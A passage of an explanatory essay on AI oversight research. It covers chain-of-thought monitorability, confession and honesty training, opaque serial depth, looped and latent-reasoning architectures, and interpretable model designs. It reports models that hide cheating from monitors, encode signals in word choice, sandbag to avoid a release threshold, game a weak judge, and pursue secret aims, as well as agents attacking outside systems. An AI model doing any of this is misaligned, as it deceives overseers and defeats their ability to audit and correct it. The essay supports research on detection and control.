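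Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the cheat was easy and probably required little or no reasoning. He added that a model trained on a single task can learn habits specific to that task. Later research weakens the second objection. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models that had learned concealment from training on outputs also used it on unfamiliar tasks.

### Separating the reasoner from the presenter

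Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed using one model to reason about the task and another to turn the result into an answer for the user. The developer can train the second model to be polite and discreet without grading the first model's reasoning text. Because the models have separate weights, the second model's habits can't carry over directly to the first.

The reasoner could still acquire them indirectly. If both models learn from one score, and the score drops whenever the answer mentions cheating, training rewards the reasoner for writing text that leads the presenter not to mention it. The July 2025 note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* calls the two-model design Mind+Face and describes a correction that removes that penalty from the reasoner's update. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and admitting to cheating costs 0.5. If the reasoner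 passes by cheating and the answer admits it, the presenter would learn from a score of 0.5 and the reasoner from a score of 1.

This gives the reasoner no incentive to hide the cheat, but it still rewards the cheating. Developers would have to use what they read in the reasoning to repair the tests. The separation is also harder to maintain in agents. They alternate between reasoning, using tools and writing to people, so the developer would have to decide which model writes each part.

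Kokotajlo has also suggested having another model paraphrase each passage of reasoning before the reasoner continues from it. If the reasoner had hidden a signal in its choice between "big" and "large", the paraphrase would erase it, leaving no benefit for training to reinforce. A code based on meaning, such as mentioning the weather whenever the tests are weak, could survive.

Paraphrasing might also damage formulas, variable names and other exact details. It did fairly little damage to the explanations written by natural language autoencoders, but those were short descriptions, and a long calculation can't be reworded as freely. So if a model performs worse in Davies and Bearman's paraphrasing test, the paraphrase may have removed details the model legitimately needed rather than a hidden message.

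### Training for monitorability

All these measures are meant to preserve whatever monitorability a model already has. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this won't be enough, and that monitoring a chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now. Anwar and colleagues instead try to increase monitorability, without rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor. Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly produced limited and inconsistent gains.

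Their method rewards reasoning that is informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model generates n chains of thought, z₁ to z_n, each followed by an output. The score for one pair is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and π is the probability the model gives that output after a particular chain of thought. The score is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other sampled reasoning. Averaged over many samples, the score estimates the conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output.

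Suppose one chain of thought describes repairing a function and another describes editing the tests. The probability that the model then edits the tests is 0.2 after the first chain and 0.8 after the second, for an average of 0.5. If the model edits the tests after the second chain, the score before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If both chains had been vague and the probability had been 0.5 after each, the score would have been zero.

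Anwar and colleagues added two refinements. They concentrate training on the least informative 75% of chains, so that the model can't do well just by improving chains that were already clear. They also add a penalty that limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given chain. If "check the edge cases" used to lead to an honest repair, the penalty discourages the model from turning that phrase into a private signal for cheating.

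They tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to pass coding tests while evading a monitor. Another was a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on invented documents, which taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Caught by monitor before | Caught by monitor after |
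|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on code | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, denying defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding case, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers instead rewarded length until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheats. Without the penalty for changing what a chain leads to, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but raised false alarms 20.1% of the time, and the model solved far fewer problems.

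A third experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had already trained to write shorter reasoning. That training had slightly lowered its scores for clarity and completeness. On science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On subjects outside the training data, it recovered 42.4% of the loss on a broad set of academic questions and 23.6% on competition mathematics.

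The method also helped a DeepSeek-based model that nobody had deliberately degraded. After the model was trained, a monitor that read part of its reasoning could better predict whether its answer would be unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark and by about 5 percentage points on each of two others.

Anwar and colleagues found that the method reduced ability little, if at all. When they applied it to the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, accuracy went from 50.4% to 49.6% on the science questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition mathematics. The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so the apparent gain may be noise.

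### Whether this escapes the earlier problem

Unlike the training Baker and colleagues used, this method gives the model no incentive to make a cheat look innocent, because the reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict. The model also loses reward if its reasoning gives no indication of what it will do.

However, the score depends on the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model could understand might also score well. The penalty discourages new codes, but Anwar and colleagues don't claim that it rules them out. They also found no meaningful change in the model's ability to control its reasoning text on request after the training, once they allowed for length. They haven't yet established whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model actively trying to evade monitoring.

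The method is also limited as a way to find hidden objectives, because it rewards text that predicts the output, and text can do that without giving a motive. For example, the coding model that faces an impossible task might write "I'll leave the tests alone and say that I couldn't finish". This makes its output easy to predict but doesn't show whether it values honesty or wants a good grade.

Much of the improvement also came from changes in the models' behavior. In the coding experiment, the model mostly shifted to kinds of reasoning that had already led to correct code, which is good for the developer. But a developer who applied the method just before an audit would be auditing a different model, and might learn little about why the original cheated.

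### Models that describe what they have learned

A developer can also ask a model about its goals and train it to answer truthfully, but only if the model can describe what it has learned. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of a policy, such as preferring risky options, without stating the policy. The models could then say things like "I take risky options". They could also report different policies for different personas, and policies that applied only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

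A model that knows its objective may still lie about it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make GPT-4.1 more honest by training it to admit factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, one where the assistant answered correctly and one where it answered wrongly. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant told the truth. The 770 conversations contained no hidden objectives.

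The researchers tested the model on four long tasks, each with a secret aim in the system prompt and an order not to reveal it. For example, a model organising a day trip was secretly told to share the user's location with an outside email address. In control runs, the model had no secret aim. After each task, they asked the model about its objectives.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret aim, so its F1 score was 0. After the training, the score rose to 0.98 out of 1, with false confessions in at most 1% of control runs. Li and colleagues also split each aim into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. When given a harmless cover story, the trained model revealed just as much on three of the four tasks.

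One follow-up experiment suggests that the model learned more than a habit of saying "no, that was false". The researchers repeated the training with very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answers. Most of the effect on secret aims disappeared when the admissions matched the correct answers, but much of it returned when they matched the model's own answers.

The training made the model more candid but did not make it behave better. It completed its secret aims and evaded a monitor about as often as before. When the system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the instruction to keep the secret was in the system prompt, the model may have become more honest partly because it was less obedient, though Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause.

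### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, explains whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

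On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved half the time, 8.8% of its misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed. OpenAI says most failures came from genuine confusion.

The model could in principle learn to deceive the confession judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If it cheats, it might also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge. But it could instead confess and point to the evidence, and if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the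 time, confessing has the higher expected reward.

OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to label its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their actual length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the letters, while the model came to confess to nearly all of them. This supports the argument for cheats that are easy to demonstrate, but a hidden motive may leave no evidence that the model could point to.

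Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The model had become more likely to admit misbehaviour on most tests, but it seemed to have got worse at admitting deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model learns that developers won't release it if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to avoid the threshold, which is the explanation an auditor looking for a hidden objective would need.

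Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if models write down less of their reasoning. But they are narrower than a chain of thought, because the model may answer honestly without volunteering a problem nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues gave monitors confessions instead of the chain of thought, or alongside it. Monitors with confessions often did worse than monitors with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of those tests measured the influence of a hint, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal.

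Training a model to confess might affect its ordinary work, since both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the model performs its task.

### Telling an honest report from a trained one

Some models in the Pando benchmark learned to give false reasons, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of honesty. A better test is whether a model's report changes when the facts change. Li and colleagues checked this by including runs without a secret aim. Their experiment with hard questions linked the effect to the model's beliefs.

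It is less clear whether their model was reporting on itself. In one variation, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the trained model answered questions as if it had done them. The trained model detected secret aims almost as well, although it revealed fewer details and was more easily diverted by the cover story. It had never pursued those aims, but it could read them in the prompt. Much of the method's effect may therefore have been to make the model more willing to disclose what was already in the text.

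A stronger test would use objectives that models had acquired through training and that appear nowhere in the conversation. Shenoy and colleagues came closer to this by testing their introspection adapters on AuditBench, but researchers had planted the behaviours in its models. Researchers could also compare a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. A model that did equally well on both would probably be judging the text as any monitor would, while one that did better on its own might be drawing on activations that the text doesn't show. Barak and colleagues say they hope to examine this.

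Interpretability tools could provide another check. If a researcher alters a model's representation of an objective and its behaviour changes, an honest report should change to match. *Split Personality Training* cites earlier research that found causal links between models' self-reports and their internal states. Honest self-report is therefore possible in principle, but an auditor would still have to establish such a link for the objective being audited.

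## Architectures that expose or hide reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning more informative, but the architecture determines how much reasoning the model has to write down. Some newer architectures let a model compute for longer between words. Others constrain a model's internals so that people can follow them, which usually makes the model somewhat less capable.

### How much a model can compute unread

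The number of layers roughly indicates how much a standard transformer can compute before it writes anything readable, but in unusual architectures it isn't always clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) therefore propose a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through a readable step.

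The depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because a computer can do it in three rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, then the last two totals. The depth stays the same if the computer does a million such sums side by side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models this way, and get upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Depth matters for oversight because complexity theorists believe that no shallow network of reasonable size can solve certain problems, including a general form of planning.

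The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a rule. An output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-made material, it uses only symbols whose meanings come from that material, and nobody has since altered the model to treat those symbols as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, but they can run monitorability tests only afterwards. The drawback is that a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish.

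For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each activation, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 10 layers, 4,096 values per activation and 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, for a total of 820. Doubling the size of the activations adds only 4 per layer, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they found that depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have mostly added computation by having models write more.

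The table shows how other designs would change this for a model with 10 layers that takes 1,000 reasoning steps.

| Design | What passes forward unread | Longest unread computation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing that returns to the first layer | 10 layers |
| Recurrent depth, four passes per token | The block's output, within one token | 40 layers |
| Reasoning in continuous vectors | The last activation of every step | 10,000 layers |
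| Memory that stores activations between conversations | Anything the model saves | No fixed limit |

Efficient designs don't always hide more reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same software to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network, and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model that uses a similar number of weights per token.

### Running the same layers again

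In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, each token passes through the same layers several times. If a block of 10 layers runs 4 times, the token goes through 40 layers of serial computation without the model writing any extra text. The model stores the weights of only 10 layers but does about as much computation as a model with 40 different layers.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Its layers form three groups:

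e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The opening layers P turn the text x into activations e. The recurrent block R starts from random numbers s₀ and updates them r times, using e each time. The closing layers C turn the result into probabilities p for the next token. P and C have two layers each and R has four, so with r = 32 the model has 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 effective layers but stores eight.

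The number of passes varied at random during training, so users could choose it later. Extra passes improved the model's results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to a computing load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Grade-school math problems benefited from more passes than simpler questions did. Geiping and colleagues hoped the model would learn kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. A monitor that reads text would have trouble with such reasoning.

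Later looped models have been trained on more data, including Ouro, which was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens according to *Truncate or Not?* (2026). Their advantage over ordinary models is smaller when both get the same amount of computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that looped models then tend to do worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but as well or better at reasoning. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters came close to an ordinary one with 3.9 billion on reasoning and reading comprehension when both used the same computation to answer. Training the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation.

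Each pass adds delay and memory use, which also discourages developers from using many loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that memory use grows because standard software stores separate attention data for each pass. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a large looped model whose developers used only two passes, because they judged that further computation might help more if used for a wider network, extra layers or more training data.

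Geiping and colleagues suggest saving memory by letting different passes share their stored attention data, but this would make the model much harder to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a token's early passes could then use results from the late passes of earlier tokens, so the longest unread computation would grow with every token the model writes.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

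A looped model still has to choose a word before it moves on to the next token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this requirement from the reasoning phase. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's last activation back in as the next input without turning it into a token. One such vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel instead of committing to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching. Nobody can read its intermediate steps without a tool that translates activations.

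*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text and adds a hidden channel beside it. At each step, the model combines its latest token with its last activation and takes the result as its next input. This would fail on an ordinary transformer, which has never received activations as input. Training a model to do this token by token would be slow, so the researchers used ordinary prediction for about three-quarters of training. They then ran some batches of text through the model two or three times, passing activations forward between runs. A model trained with only two runs became unstable when the feedback continued for longer, but using three runs for 3% of the batches fixed this.

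Models with a billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, with very little extra computation per token. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they were storing intermediate results in the hidden channel.

Wang and colleagues say their design doesn't increase the order of magnitude of serial computation during generation, since an ordinary transformer also does more serial computation as it writes more tokens. Sheffield and colleagues still consider it one of the most worrying designs, because the long computation no longer has to pass through the written tokens, even though the output looks like a normal chain of thought.

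Some designs, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, are harder to classify. DiffusionGemma revises many tokens together over a series of steps, passing both vectors and draft text from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what passes between steps. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as great, because the model can take 48 steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's researchers can often work out what the vectors represent, but expect this to get harder with larger models.

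### The dispute over Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

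Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said monitoring was getting harder for reasons other than changes in architecture. His reply reassured some critics. Neel Nanda wrote that he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but that gradually adding more loops could be very bad.

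Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming possibility, that Astra reasons mainly in vectors. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and to understand Astra's loss of monitorability, we need to compare it with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would have taken years. They say that the cause of the loss is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with extra depth contributing significantly.

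OpenAI attributes the loss mainly to greater ability, but the architecture could still have contributed, because running layers more than once is one way to help a model solve problems without written reasoning. OpenAI could test this by training two models that differ only in their number of loops and comparing how well monitors can read them.

Many of the critics worried more about what other companies would do. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI and shares its view of Astra, wrote that he wanted leading developers to commit to never training a frontier-scale recurrent model.

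### Forcing most weights to zero

A shallow model is more likely to write its reasoning down, but its internals are no easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the internals themselves easier to understand. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so a single calculation can involve thousands of connections. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

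To measure how interpretable a model was, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it:

1. They removed parts of the network, such as neurons, by fixing each at its average value.
2. An algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the error on the task below a target.
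3. They counted the edges in this set, which are the nonzero weights connecting its parts.

The set of parts and edges is called a circuit, and a circuit with fewer edges gives a simpler explanation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place badly damaged performance on its task, so the model did depend on the circuit.

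The circuit for quotation marks has only nine edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it was single or double. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second neuron's output.

This kind of understanding lets researchers predict failures that nobody has seen. Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A method that could do this for motives would meet the standard of predicting a model's behaviour in an untried situation, but recognising that it is being graded is a much more complicated task for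 a model than matching brackets.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights poorly. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

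The researchers hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to look for patterns in them that also occur in ordinary models. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks translating between the activations of the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important subject such as deception, which would require fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

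A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each named concept in a list applies, then makes its prediction from those estimates. A model that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate "red wings" and "curved beak". If it makes a mistake, a person can see which estimate was wrong and correct it.

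According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), the largest public language model designed to be interpretable is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built it. Guide Labs used software to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model learned to predict both the text and these labels.

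Steerling's concepts come between its last transformer layer and the step that scores possible next tokens. According to Guide Labs' documentation, the model replaces the last activation with a sum of three parts: the named concepts, an unnamed remainder and a small correction. Each token's score is the sum of these parts' contributions. If the named concepts "medicine" and "urgency" add 1.2 and 0.6 to the score for "hospital", the remainder adds 0.9 and the correction adds 0.1, the score is 2.8, and named concepts account for 64% of it.

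Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder. This is a much better tradeoff than weight sparsity offers, although Steerling, at 8 billion parameters, is still far smaller than frontier models.

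However, Steerling explains much less of the computation than a sparse circuit does. All the transformer layers come before the concepts and work as they would in any other model. The concepts can show that "urgency" made the word "hospital" more likely, but not how the layers before them identified the case as urgent. For the same reason, a coding model's named concepts might include "testing" and "honesty" without showing whether its goal in reporting a failure is to inform the user or to earn a high grade.

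A concept's strength can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a model must decide on loans using a single concept, "low income". It might give low-income applicants from one district a strength of 0.91 and those from another 0.93. A person would read both as "low income", but the next step can use the difference to penalise a district. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model achieves above the maximum possible from the true concepts alone. If knowing each applicant's true income category allows at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 87%, the leakage is 7 percentage points.

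Steerling is designed to pass such information through its unnamed remainder, because no list of concepts could cover everything in ordinary text. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary for a model to be accurate and still respond to corrections. This is reasonable for general use, but an auditor has more reason to worry, because a hidden objective is unlikely to be on a list of concepts drawn from ordinary documents. It would probably pass through the remainder, where the auditor would need the same interpretability tools as in any other model.

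An outside test also raises doubts about the named concepts. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised the dangerous cases. It missed 85 of the 132 written by a doctor. The researchers then changed the concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 errors but made the model miss 25 of the 47 cases it had got right. Changing random concepts did about as well. The best setting turned the danger-related concepts off, which shouldn't have helped if those concepts made the model give a warning.

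The test graded answers by keyword search, which is a weakness, and the Guide Labs model may not have followed the instructions well, since the company described its initial release as a base model. Still, on this task the Guide Labs model was harder to correct than an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, even though it was designed for correction. In the same study, steering Qwen along a single direction corrected 19 of 79 errors and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

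### Building from small, checkable steps

Other proposals leave the networks opaque but limit what each one does. In 2023, the AI company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, which would build systems that reason only in ways that people use and can follow. To write a program, such a system might draft a specification, choose a design, write each function and test it. It would keep a separate record of each stage for people to check. Conjecture wanted to keep the opaque part of each step small enough that people could predict its limits.

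This fits well with limiting unread computation. A group of models that communicate only in ordinary text has no more opaque depth than its deepest model, by Sheffield and colleagues' measure. But a series of steps that each look reasonable can still mislead people. For example, a model that writes the tests could make them slightly too easy every time, and they would look ordinary in the record. Requiring human-style steps also rules out any method that works better because it differs from how people think.

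In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to avoid hidden goals by having no goals at all. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would not act in the world. It could help with research, or estimate the risk of an AI agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high.

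An auditor would then need to check whether the answers are accurate, which is easier than checking motives if the facts eventually become known. But training might still produce a system that distorts its answers to bring about some result. People could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking what action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Both ideas began as research proposals without a trained general-purpose system, so there was no performance gap to compare with Steerling's 10%.

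### Who would pay for readability

Developers are unlikely to accept a hundredfold increase in cost for readable circuits. They are more likely to accept a gap like Steerling's, especially in medicine or lending, where customers may need explanations. But companies sell their most capable models partly on being ahead of competitors, so even a 10% gap could be too much for them.

Avoiding deep recurrence should be easier, because developers only have to forgo an improvement they don't yet rely on. The size of that improvement is disputed. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the comparisons at equal computation found both gains and losses. Deep recurrence would also hide more of a model's reasoning, making it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its output. If running many loops became clearly profitable,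 a company that held back alone would lose customers without preventing the technique from spreading.

Developers could more easily hold back together if they could check on one another. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies track and publish the opaque depth of their models. To avoid revealing an architecture, a company could report the depth as a multiple of a public model's. Such a figure would have made Pachocki's statement more useful by letting readers compare Astra with its immediate predecessors. But it wouldn't show whether a model with low opaque depth had learned to write misleading reasoning.

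In the Lawfare article *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinize. They begin with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Law often treats the same harm differently depending on whether someone caused it deliberately, recklessly or by accident. An AI system may not have intentions in the legal sense, but a court deciding what its developer should have foreseen would still want to know why it acted. If the only record of its reasoning were its activations, the court would have to rely on experts whose tools often produce false details.

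Some researchers doubt that readable text is worth so much protection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that strategies that depend on a legible chain of thought are doomed in the long run, and argued that efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond it. A colleague who writes under the name roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would match or beat those that read the chain of thought. If interpretability works that well on ordinary models, developers would have little reason to use special architectures or avoid recurrence.

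Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop Redwood's depth measure, replied that if interpretability overtook chain-of-thought monitoring within a year, it would only be because the chain of thought had lost most of its value. Current results support his caution, since tools for reading activations haven't yet helped auditors predict natural behaviours better than the transcript does. Recurrence would also make reading activations harder, because auditors would have to follow a long computation with no text to check it against.
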